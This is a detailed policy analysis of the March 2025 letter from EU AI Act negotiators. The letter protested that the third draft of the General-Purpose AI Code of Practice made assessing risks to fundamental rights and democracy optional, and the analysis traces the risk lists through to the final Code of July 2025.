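# The AI Act negotiators' letter of March 2025 on the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

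## What the AI Act required and how three drafts of the Code listed the risks

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and one chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market, called a provider, may sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) and use it to show that it complies with the Act. In March 2025, while independent experts were still drafting the Code, eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, led the group. They objected that the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) let providers of the most powerful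 models choose whether to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

The complaint was about which risks a provider must assess. The draft required every signatory (a provider that has signed the Code) with such a model to look for large-scale risks, estimate them and reduce them where necessary. Four kinds of risk had to be assessed in every case. Risks to fundamental rights were not among the four, partly because of how the Act defines its terms and partly because of how the drafters used the definition.

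### How a model enters the strictest class

All providers of general-purpose models have duties on documentation and copyright, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" have heavier duties. *Article 51* of the Act gives two ways for a model to be classified as one.

One way for a model to enter the class is to have high-impact capabilities, which the European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold therefore rises as the most advanced models improve. The co-legislators (the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which together adopted the Act) added that a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Under *Article 52*, the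 provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission. It may argue that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class.

The Commission can also designate a model as belonging to the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model has equivalent capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to them. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex XIII*. They begin with the model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data and the computation used for training. Because the Act includes impact, a model could in principle enter the class because of its effect, without being at the technical frontier. The European Commission has accordingly described systemic risks as coming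 from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact.

Article 55, which has applied since 2 August 2025, sets out what the provider must then do. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level that stem from developing, marketing or using the model. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. The duty to assess and mitigate covers every risk that meets the definition of systemic risk, and the provider may not leave any out.

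The Act defined systemic risk but left the listing of risks to the Code. Article 56 required the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, to encourage the drawing up of codes of practice. The Office and a board of member-state representatives were to aim for codes covering at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including "the identification of the type and nature of the systemic risks". According to Recital 116, codes should help to establish a taxonomy of those risks.

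Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that signs gets a convenient way to demonstrate compliance, while one that does not must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Under the preamble to the third draft, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and a gap in the Code does not free a provider from its responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Article 55 therefore still formally covers a risk that is removed from the Code's list, but the list matters a great deal in practice because it determines which work every signatory has promised to do and which work depends on somebody's judgement.

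### What counts as a systemic risk

The definition is in Article 3(65). It is one long sentence, and it makes more sense in pieces.

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. This is the opening condition.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market.
- That impact must come either from the models' reach or from negative effects, actual or reasonably foreseeable. The effects may be on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
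- It must be possible for the risk to spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, from the model into the many products that other companies build on it.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights as one of the things such a risk may damage, but damage to rights is not enough by itself. The risk must also be *specific to* the capabilities of the most advanced models. Suppose a company uses a model to rank job applicants and the model marks down women. That harms a fundamental right, and the harm is large if thousands of employers use products built on the same model. But a far simpler program can discriminate too. On a strict reading, where a risk is specific only if weaker models could not pose it, ordinary discrimination probably fails this condition. On a looser reading, where advanced capabilities need only make the risk markedly worse or spread it much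 further, large-scale discrimination can pass. Article 3 does not define "specific", so the text alone does not settle which reading is correct.

The co-legislators gave examples of systemic risks in *Recital 110*, which is about this definition. Recitals explain an EU law's purpose and guide its interpretation but do not create duties of their own. Recital 110 first lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists risks that "international approaches" had already identified, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, models that copy themselves, harmful bias and discrimination, and disinformation or harm to privacy "with threats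 to democratic values and human rights". The recital does not rank the weapons above discrimination. Its list is not exhaustive, and it states that systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, which fits better with the looser reading of "specific".

### Who wrote the Code, and by when

The AI Office chose thirteen independent experts to write the Code as Chairs and vice-chairs, and required that they have no financial interests in the matter. They divided the work among four groups. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the group on transparency and copyright, which concerned all providers. The other three groups dealt only with models with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake the one on governance.

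Work on the Code began in October 2024, with a legal deadline of 2 May 2025. The Chairs published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) in November, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 19 December and the third draft on 11 March 2025. Around 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). They included companies, civil society groups, academics and member-state representatives. An opening consultation received 427 submissions, and surveys on the first and second drafts received 354 and 336. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself.

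### The three lists

In the table, "required" means that every signatory with a model in the systemic-risk class had to treat the risk as systemic and assess it.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required |
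| Automated AI research | Required, as a separate risk | Required, within loss of human oversight | Required, within loss of control |
| Manipulation | Required, including disinformation and election interference | Required if large-scale and harmful, including election interference | Required, as targeted distortion of people's behaviour |
| Discrimination | Required if large-scale and illegal | Required if large-scale and illegal | Optional list |
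| Privacy | Example of a further risk | Additional risk | Optional list |
| Democratic processes in general | Example of a further risk | Additional risk | Optional list |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Additional risk | Optional list |

The first draft listed six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic. It then added, in a single sentence, that signatories "may identify" others, such as risks to privacy, democratic processes and fundamental rights. The Chairs acknowledged that this was provisional and asked readers what criteria should make a risk systemic and which risks should be added to the main list next.

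The second draft divided the risks into two levels. The upper level had five "selected" risks, down from six only because the drafters had merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight. A separate section below it covered additional risks, including those to infrastructure and reliability, fundamental rights such as privacy, and any other large-scale harm to matters such as democratic processes or the environment. The draft was inconsistent about how binding this lower level was. In the section itself, signatories "commit to considering" these risks, but in Commitment 7, which sets out the process for identifying risks, they are only "invited to draw from" them. The AI Office added a note suggesting that the lists might eventually belong in official guidelines, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for providers that never sign the Code.

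### What the third draft changed

The lower level existed before the third draft, which moved risks between the levels and rewrote the rules for each.

In the December draft, discrimination was one of five risks that every signatory had to assess. The March draft moved it to the optional list in Appendix 1.2, where "risk to non-discrimination" was an example under fundamental rights, alongside freedom of expression and privacy. The required list, in Appendix 1.1, now had four entries: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Appendix 1.4 still listed discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk, so providers had to consider it when working out how other risks might arise.

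The third draft kept manipulation on the required list but redefined it. The second draft, from December, had tied it to fundamental rights and democratic values and gave large-scale election interference as an example. The third draft defined it as the targeted distortion of people's behaviour, especially through multi-turn conversations, that leads them to decisions they would not otherwise have made and causes significant harm on a large scale. The new examples were large-scale fraud, the manipulation of high-stakes decision makers and the exploitation of people because of protected characteristics. A campaign that persuades voters one at a time might well still qualify. The slow corruption of public debate, which the second draft had expressly covered, fits the new definition less easily, and "risk to democratic processes" was now on the optional list.

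For the lower level of risks, Measure II.3.1 was more binding than the invitation it replaced, even though the heading of Appendix 1.2 promised only "potential consideration", which is weaker than "commit to considering". A signatory first had to select all four required risks. It then had to select ("shall additionally select") any other systemic risks it could reasonably foresee its model posing, provided they were specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. In judging what was foreseeable, it had to take account, "as appropriate", of the optional list, research, similar models and the views of experts and affected groups. "Optional list" is therefore shorthand, since a provider that foresaw a qualifying risk to privacy, for example, had to select it.

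But the provider decided whether the risk was foreseeable and whether it was specific, and the definition is unclear about specificity. The Chairs had settled both questions in advance for the four required risks. For everything else, a signatory could conclude in good faith that nothing qualified. It did have to document its selection in a report on the model, which went to the AI Office by the time of release, so the AI Office could have challenged a thin selection. Appendix 1.3 also directed providers towards harms that arrive quickly, cascade, are hard to reverse or come from a small number of actors or events. Biased hiring spread over many employers has few of these features. And although the Chairs' measure used the word "shall", their own commentary described the additional risks as ones that "providers may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". The negotiators therefore had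 some reason to read the list as optional.

Some duties were compulsory only for the required list. The main one was to define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of danger, based for instance on what a model can do, with at least one level that the provider treats as unacceptable. The Chairs' example for cyber offence was a model that can fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state, at a cost no higher than that of human experts. The second draft had required tiers for every identified risk, but the third required them only for the four risks on the required list, because stakeholders had said that tiers might not suit the others. For these four, providers also had to use best efforts to express their estimates through quantitative indicators that track how close a model is to the next tier, and they had to forecast when they would first build a model with the capabilities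 that a tier describes. For a risk selected from the optional list, providers still needed at least one worked-out scenario, an estimate of the risk's level and a criterion for whether that level was acceptable.

### The drafters' reason

Directly under the required list, the Chairs explained that they had narrowed it to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They wrote that some of the risks they had earlier considered for the list were serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the Act's chapters on AI systems (finished products, not the models inside them), the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act (which governs online platforms) and the Digital Markets Act (which governs the largest of those platforms).

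These are two arguments. The one from specificity concerns what Article 3(65) means, and it depends on the strict reading being correct. It is less persuasive because the same Chairs had placed large-scale illegal discrimination on the required list less than three months earlier, under the same definition.

The argument from other laws has some merit as a way to divide the work. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends heavily on how an employer uses it, and the company that builds the tool knows far more about that than the company that trained the underlying model. Yet the Chairs had given the best reply in December, when they warned that a model could carry illegal discriminatory patterns into "many downstream systems". Only the model's provider can correct that at the source. The definition also has no exception for risks that another law covers. The Chairs did not match the risks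 they moved to the laws they named, so a reader could not tell from their explanation which of those laws would make a provider test its model for election interference.

They gave uncertainty as a separate reason for keeping an open-ended second list. Methods for assessing these risks were immature, and they did not want to lock in "an inappropriately small set of systemic risks" or of techniques for dealing with them. Uncertainty is a good reason to let the list grow, but it does not explain why discrimination, which was already on it, had to be removed.

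## The letter of March 2025 and its legal argument

The eight negotiators wrote to Virkkunen two weeks after the third draft came out. They complained that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary", and that this "was never the intention" of the deal they had struck. "Entirely" was an overstatement, since the draft still required signatories to select further risks that met its conditions. But the complaint was fair in that the provider decided whether a risk met those conditions.

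### Who signed, and when

Benifei's name comes first. Carme Artigas had negotiated for the Council during Spain's presidency in the second half of 2023. The other six had been shadow rapporteurs, the members who negotiate a law for their political groups. Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune came from the centre-right European People's Party, Svenja Hahn from the liberal Renew group, and Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky from the Greens. Petar Vitanov, like Benifei, came from the Socialists and Democrats.

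The Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, one of the lead negotiators, did not sign the letter. Benifei signed as "Rapporteur of the AI Act", but he had shared that post with Tudorache, and IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* more accurately describes him as a co-rapporteur. No one from the Left or from the groups to the right of the European People's Party signed either. The signatories still range from the Greens to the centre-right, so it is hard to dismiss the letter as one party's complaint. But the eight signed as individuals, and neither the Parliament nor the Council adopted the letter. The Court of Justice, which has the last word on EU law, interprets a law by its wording, context and purpose, so what negotiators recall of their intentions more than a year later is at most evidence.

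Press reports disagree on the letter's date and on how many members of Parliament signed it. The published letter is undated. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise 'great concern'*, reported on the morning of 25 March that the negotiators had sent it that day, and Meyer (2025), in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, gave the same date. Agence Europe (2025), in *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reported that seven members had sent it "at the end of last week". 25 March is the safer date, because Bertuzzi was writing that day and Meyer published the full text. According to the signature block, five of the eight signatories were sitting members, Clune and Vitanov were former members, and Artigas was a former Spanish minister.

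### The argument in five steps

The letter has most of its legal references in footnotes, and its points are not numbered. This section sets out the argument in order.

1. The Act exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, and its definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. Risks to them are therefore systemic risks.
2. Which models belong in the strictest class is one question, and which risks their providers must assess is another. The draft confuses the two, because it takes a test meant for classifying models and applies it to risks.
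3. The Digital Services Act (DSA) works in a similar way for large online platforms. Once a model is in the class, its risks are significant by nature, and nobody needs to test them again for severity or significance.
4. Only the legislature may decide the essential rules on a subject, so a code may not narrow what the co-legislators agreed.
5. Virkkunen should, if necessary, reject a code that fails to reflect these principles.

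### The clause that the letter leaves out

The letter's appeal to the Act's purpose is sound but limited, and its use of the definition of systemic risk is flawed. The letter quotes Article 3(65) twice, both times omitting the opening clause, under which a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The narrower reading rests on those words, and the definition's mention of fundamental rights does not override them.

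A defender of the narrower reading can argue that the clause, which comes first in the definition, must have some effect. If every large harm from a powerful model counted as systemic, deleting the clause would not change which risks the definition covers. Recital 110 does mention bias, but a recital cannot cancel a condition in an article. The defender can also argue that the condition is practical, because the heavier duties bind only a handful of providers. If a small model discriminates in hiring as readily as a large one, an employer can use the small one, and testing the large one does not help the rejected applicant. A law that binds the employer protects her in both cases. Helping an amateur to build a biological weapon is different because, on this view, only the most advanced models can do it, so testing those models addresses the danger directly.

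Some on the industry side wanted to go further than the Chairs. The Disruptive Competition Project's blog post *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* criticised the draft for exceeding the Act and objected even to including harmful manipulation unless the Code tied it to a model's high-impact capabilities.

The letter's charge of confusion is weak as worded. The co-legislators put the words "high-impact capabilities" in both the rule on classification and the rule on risks, so the drafters did not carry them over from one to the other.

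The letter could have made a better version of this charge. Beyond the four risks on its required list, the third draft covered only risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of the model in question. But the Commission could classify a model with mediocre abilities as having systemic risk because it has a hundred million users. Such a model may have no high-impact capabilities, so no risk could be specific to them. Its provider would then assess only the four required risks, even though the model was classified because of its reach. The co-legislators can hardly have wanted that. Article 3(65) could be read as referring to the capabilities of general-purpose models as a kind, rather than those of the particular model. That reading would remove the problem from the Act's definition, but not from the draft, which referred to the particular model.

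Three days after the letter, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, gave the example of R1, a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to DeepSeek, R1 fell below the Act's threshold for training computation, but the Commission could still have classified it as posing systemic risk, for instance because of its number of users. The three argued that DeepSeek could then have signed the Code and ignored bias, harmful content and disinformation altogether. This overstates a real gap, because harmful manipulation was on the required list and covers some disinformation.

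### The comparison with online platforms

The DSA imposes its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and elections, without first having to show that the risks come from their size. The negotiators wanted the same approach for AI models.

The analogy with the DSA also supports the opposite reading. In the DSA, the co-legislators listed the risks in the law itself, so they evidently knew how to write a list without a condition attached. In the AI Act, they instead wrote a definition that begins with a condition and left the listing to codes of practice.

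The comparison also misses the main objection, because it concerns whether a risk is *significant*, while the narrower reading depends on whether it is *specific*. To make the point, the letter describes systemic risks, in quotation marks, as "significant due to their reach". The Act's phrase is "having a significant impact on the Union market due to their reach", so the quotation turns a condition that a risk must meet into a description of all such risks.

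The argument does have force against the draft's Appendix 1.3, which emphasises fast, cascading and irreversible harms. Article 3(65) contains none of these tests. The Act defines risk in general as a combination of probability and severity, so a provider may reasonably spend more effort on the graver risks, but the drafters added speed and irreversibility.

### CDT's reply to the narrower reading

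The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, had challenged the narrower reading a week before the letter, in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Its main objection was that the draft made risks pass two tests. A model first had to cross the threshold for the strictest class, and then someone had to show that a given risk came from the model's most advanced capabilities. CDT thought the second test redundant, because Recital 111 already requires thresholds to be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk. This argument is not quite sufficient, because a threshold can predict that a model is dangerous without identifying which of its dangers the law covers.

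CDT's arguments from other parts of the Act are stronger. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents, which under the Act include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. It would be odd if a provider had to report such a breach but never had to look for the risk beforehand. The Act also lets the Commission write its own specifications when technical standards neglect fundamental rights. CDT found it "perplexing" that the same neglect should be acceptable in a code.

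CDT also cited research that addressed the narrower reading directly. It found that larger models understood African American English better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. If so, some discrimination grows with model scale and may not be just an old problem that better models inherit. The finding is good evidence for this one form of bias on the looser reading of "specific", but it does not help on the strict reading, since smaller models showed some prejudice too. Scale is also only a rough proxy for high-impact capabilities, and a result on dialect does not show that every kind of discrimination gets worse as models grow.

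Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues reported that the negotiators took Recital 110 "intentionally and almost entirely" from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a set of international commitments for developers of advanced AI. The Hiroshima text already listed harmful bias, discrimination and threats to democratic values as risks of advanced systems. Laura Caroli, one of the three writers, had advised Benifei for ten years and helped to write the Act. She was hardly neutral, but she was in a position to know, and her account supports the letter on what the negotiators meant. It does not explain why they also kept the condition in Article 3(65).

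The Chairs had also argued that other laws would deal better with some of the risks they moved. CDT went through those laws one at a time.

- **The AI Act's rules for finished products.** Most of the duties on fundamental rights concern high-risk systems, and a product built on a powerful model may not be one. Even the maker of a high-risk system has to manage only those risks that it can reasonably reduce by designing the system or by supplying technical information. A bias inside somebody else's model may be out of its reach.
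- **The General Data Protection Regulation.** European data protection authorities had concluded that they must judge case by case whether a model is anonymous and so falls outside the regulation. Providers were largely left to work out for themselves which safeguards they needed.
- **The DSA.** Its risk assessments do cover fundamental rights, but a company that only develops models does not have to carry them out. It would also have to run a very large platform or search engine.
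- **The Digital Markets Act.** It contains no duties on fundamental rights at all.

This is a good answer to the claim that other laws already cover the matter, but it does not settle what Article 3(65) means, because the co-legislators may simply have left a gap in protection. CDT also overstated parts of its case. It wrote that the draft omitted environmental risk altogether, but the optional list included "risk to the environment". It also wrote that the draft had removed "all incentives" to consider fundamental rights, but Article 55 still applied.

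### Whether a voluntary code can overstep the legislature

The letter bases its principle that a code may not narrow the law on a case about migrants at sea, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2012), case C-355/10. The Council had used a power to fill in details of the Schengen Borders Code to adopt rules on intercepting boats and on search and rescue. The Parliament sued, and the Court annulled the rules because they involved political choices that required legislation. The letter quotes paragraph 64, which restates the principle that the legislature must lay down the essential rules itself and may not delegate them.

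The General-Purpose AI Code differs from the Council's rules in that case, which were an official act under a delegated power. Independent experts wrote the Code, and companies choose whether to sign it. The Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), describes it as non-binding. Caroli herself, in CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, had earlier called it a voluntary document inspired by standardisation, in which companies and others agree on technical rules. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also had safeguards that formally kept it from narrowing the law: under its preamble, gaps in the Code released nobody from the Act, and under its glossary, the Act's definitions prevailed over any competing interpretation.

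The case would fit much better if the Commission used its power under Article 56(6) to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" in the EU. The Act does not define that phrase. Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025), in *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, compared it to German labour law, under which the state can extend a collective agreement to a whole sector, and suggested that a generally valid code could bind every provider, including those that refused to sign. If the Commission gave such force to an unlawfully short list, its act would be open to the kind of challenge that succeeded in 2012. But the judges would first have to decide what Article 3(65) means, because if the narrower reading is correct, the Code has not narrowed anything.

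A code also has some legal effect without that step. Kutterer and Karathanasis point out that the Commission takes account of commitments in codes when it sets fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. They go too far in writing that signing an adequate code brings a presumption of conformity, because under the provisions they reprint, only harmonised standards do. Providers may "rely on" a code, which is weaker than a presumption, though a company's lawyers may well consider it good enough.

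The negotiators could have used a plainer provision. Article 56(6) also requires the AI Office and the board of member-state representatives to assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The dispute was about whether a required list of four risks covers Article 55, and an argument based on Article 56(6) needs no case law about borders.

It also gave the demand for rejection a legal basis, since the AI Office could find a code inadequate and the Commission was free not to approve one. But rejection risked working against the letter's aims. The Commission could then write common rules but was not obliged to, so providers might have ended up with the duties in Article 55 and no agreed list.

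### How many of the letter's harms the draft still covered

To show what was at stake, the letter's authors named several things that providers of powerful models might do. The draft treated them unevenly.

| Harm named in the letter | Place in the third draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign interference and election manipulation | Partly on the required list, as harmful manipulation; other risks to democratic processes on the optional list |
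| Discrimination | Optional list, except where manipulation exploits people's protected characteristics |
| Restricting freedom of information | Optional list, under freedom of expression |
| Spreading illegal content | Optional list |
| Policies that make models less reliable | Not a listed risk, but unreliability was a possible source of one |
| More extreme political positions among providers | Not listed |

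The letter overstated the change on elections. The threshold for harmful manipulation was fairly low. As a guide, the risk existed unless a provider could rule out, without reasonable doubt, that its model would enable an AI system to use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Chatbots that talked people out of voting would probably qualify, though a flood of untargeted false articles might not. Hacking a country's voting systems would come under cyber offence.

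If a provider deliberately tilts its model towards a political party, requiring that provider to assess the danger offers little protection. Outside assessors could help, but, as CDT noted, the draft required them to examine only the risks that the provider had identified.

### The first responses

A spokesperson told Meyer that the Commission would answer the letter in due course and that it "reserves its position at this stage pending the final draft" on whether to approve the Code. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who chaired the governance group, responded for the drafters on 27 March. She remarked on how strongly the letter dealt with the law's scope, noted its suggestions for the text and said that the drafters looked forward to working with all stakeholders on the final version. In the remarks Meyer published, she did not defend the narrower reading.

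Benifei and other former negotiators met the AI Office's experts on 25 March, the day of the letter, and he came away hopeful that "there is space for improvement".

Benifei, who chaired the Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States, also suspected a political motive. He told Meyer that he thought there was American pressure, and that it would be "very naive" to think that concessions would satisfy the Trump administration. In February the US vice-president, JD Vance, had warned European governments in Paris that tightening the rules on American technology companies would be a "terrible mistake". Virkkunen had previously insisted that the EU applied its technology rules consistently to companies from every country.

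Benifei offered this as an opinion, and Meyer's report contains no evidence that Washington influenced the list of risks. A commercial motive would explain the change just as well. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues described a civil society workshop on 24 March at which one participant, anonymous under the meeting's rules, spoke of the need to ask less of AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The Chairs also needed companies to sign the code. Caroli had warned during the previous round that a code made "against" industry would have no legitimacy.

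## How the final Code of July 2025 answered the letter

The final Code requires every signatory to look for risks to fundamental rights and democracy, but signatories still decide for themselves whether the risks they find count as systemic. The Chairs settled on this after more than three months of pressure from both sides.

### Pressure from both sides

Within days of the negotiators' letter, sixteen organisations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights, sent Virkkunen their own letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They cited the negotiators as confirmation that the Chairs had misread the Act, and they wanted fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images on the required list. One practical argument for the draft was that companies could comply easily by building on their existing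 safety frameworks. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks made no meaningful attempt to address human rights or child abuse material.

Industry pushed the other way. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Chairs to take harmful manipulation off the required list too. It argued that manipulation depends mostly on how a company builds a product around a model, and that Article 5 of the Act already prohibits it in products. It also asked for outside assessment of models to be optional. If the Chairs had agreed to remove manipulation, the required list would have lost the entry that matters most for elections.

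Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, objected to what was on the required list, not to omissions from it as the negotiators had. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on the third draft, repeated this objection, which the company had first raised in the autumn. It welcomed plans for regular updates because companies could then concentrate on more immediate risks and would not have to predict the technology years ahead.

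Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) reported in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* that the US government also objected in April. Its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments that the Code should not be adopted in its current form. The American letter called the Code "excessively burdensome", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. US companies still kept talking to the drafters. An AI Office official told Kroet (*US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*, 2025) that the companies' attitude did not seem to have changed with the administration.

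The Chairs missed the legal deadline of 2 May. Communia's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) attributes the delay to stakeholders who pushed back against the text. According to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, a coalition that included the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton warned against giving in to industry on 25 June. Five days later, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) complained that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access to the process. The Commission published the Code on 10 July. It had promised the negotiators an answer in due course but does not appear to have published a written reply to their letter.

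### How a signatory must look for risks

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, the Chairs and vice-chairs of the three groups concerned, set out the duties on systemic risk in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. Its Measure 2.1 requires signatories to cover the four risks on the required list, now in Appendix 1.4, and to search for others in three steps.

1. The signatory compiles a list of risks that could come from its model and could be systemic. It works from five types of risk, which match the five kinds of harm in the Act's definition and so include risks to fundamental rights.
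2. It analyses the nature and the sources of the risks on that list.
3. It identifies, from this analysis, which of them are systemic.

Appendix 1.1 gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" in the first step. They include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, the environment, critical infrastructure, public mental health and the concentration of power. They also include illegal, hateful and false content, for which the appendix names child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as examples. Most of these were on the optional list in March, when a provider had to take account of them only "as appropriate". A signatory might still leave out an example, since drawing upon a list doesn't quite mean copying it in full. But it could hardly skip fundamental rights altogether, since they are one of the five types.

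The signatory must also consider information about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents, and anything relevant that the AI Office has communicated. This gives the AI Office a simple way to raise a neglected risk before the signatory finishes its list.

The old dispute returns in the third step, where Appendix 1.2.1 repeats three conditions from Article 3(65) as the "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk: specificity to high-impact capabilities, significant market impact and spread at scale. The Chairs therefore kept the condition missing from the letter's quotations.

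The drafters did change the wording. The third draft referred to the capabilities of the particular model, so the provider of a popular but technically ordinary model might have been able to end its search by pointing out that the model was not at the frontier. The final Code refers to high-impact capabilities in general, as the Act does, so that argument alone is no longer enough. A separate list of "contributing characteristics" includes reach, along with the speed, cascading effects and irreversibility that the third draft had emphasised.

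"Specific" still has no definition. On the day of publication, the Chairs and vice-chairs issued a statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that came close to the strict reading. They called specificity to the most advanced capabilities the core of the Act's definition, and asked the European Commission to announce that it would interpret the obligations as applying only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They were worried partly because they had written the chapter for five to fifteen providers, but expected hundreds of models to cross the Act's computation threshold within a few years. Their statement is not part of the Code and is not binding, but a provider that wanted a short list of risks would have good reason to quote it. In its questions and answers on the final Code, the Commission also described systemic risk as specific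 to high-impact capabilities, but did not explain how strictly it interprets the word.

### What changed on the required list

The four compulsory risks have the same names as in March. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) finds almost no reference to fundamental rights among them, apart from a very limited one under harmful manipulation. That is fair, but the Chairs had rewritten the manipulation entry in a way that matters for the letter.

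The third draft defined harmful manipulation as the targeted distortion of people's behaviour. The final definition covers "human behaviour or beliefs", names large populations as well as high-stakes decision-makers as possible targets, and mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights. A chatbot campaign that gives voters a false polling date clearly qualifies. A flood of false articles aimed at a whole electorate was a doubtful case under the March wording, but it now fits fairly well if somebody is using it strategically. But the Chairs dropped the guide that treated the risk as present unless a provider could rule it out beyond reasonable doubt.

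### A hiring model under three versions of the Code

Suppose a provider tests its model on job applications and finds that it ranks women below equally qualified men. Software companies are about to build the model into hiring tools for thousands of employers.

| Version | What the provider must do | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk, assess it and set risk tiers | Whether this bias amounts to large-scale illegal discrimination, and where the tiers lie |
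| Third draft, March 2025 | Select the risk if it is foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, and document the selection | Whether the risk meets those conditions and, if so, what level is acceptable |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Search for risks to fundamental rights, analyse those it lists and describe the process to the AI Office | Whether the bias could be systemic, whether it is specific to high-impact capabilities and, if so, whether tiers suit it |

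The second draft was the strictest of the three for this provider, but it still left room for judgement. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* criticised the section on systemic risk for being ambiguous and leaving too much to providers' subjective assessment.

Under the third draft, the provider could not easily have called the risk unforeseeable, because it had just found it. But it could have written that smaller models also mark women down, concluded that the risk was not specific to its model's advanced capabilities, and ended its assessment of the risk there.

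The final Code requires the provider to do more before deciding whether the risk is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The provider has to take its own test result into account when it compiles the list of risks. It also has to consider the sources of risk in Appendix 1.3, which include discriminatory bias and the number of businesses and people using the model. It may still conclude, as before, that the risk is not specific to those capabilities. That is probably correct on the strict reading, but on the looser reading it depends on facts about the model. If employers give the new model decisions they would never have given a weaker one, its advanced capabilities are part of the reason the bias spreads, and the provider ought to treat the risk as systemic.

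A provider that answers no must still describe its search in the report on the model that it gives the AI Office, normally by the time of release. The Code requires it to describe the process but not to explain why it rejected each risk, so a vague paragraph might pass at first. But signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request, so an official could ask why a provider had dropped hiring bias.

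The Code also applies after release. If the model's involvement leads to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, the signatory must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of that involvement, even if it had not classed the bias as a systemic risk. The incident then informs later searches for such risks and may oblige the signatory to update its report. But someone must first trace the harm to the model, and a rejected applicant seldom knows which software ranked her, let alone which model it uses.

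### What follows once a provider accepts the risk

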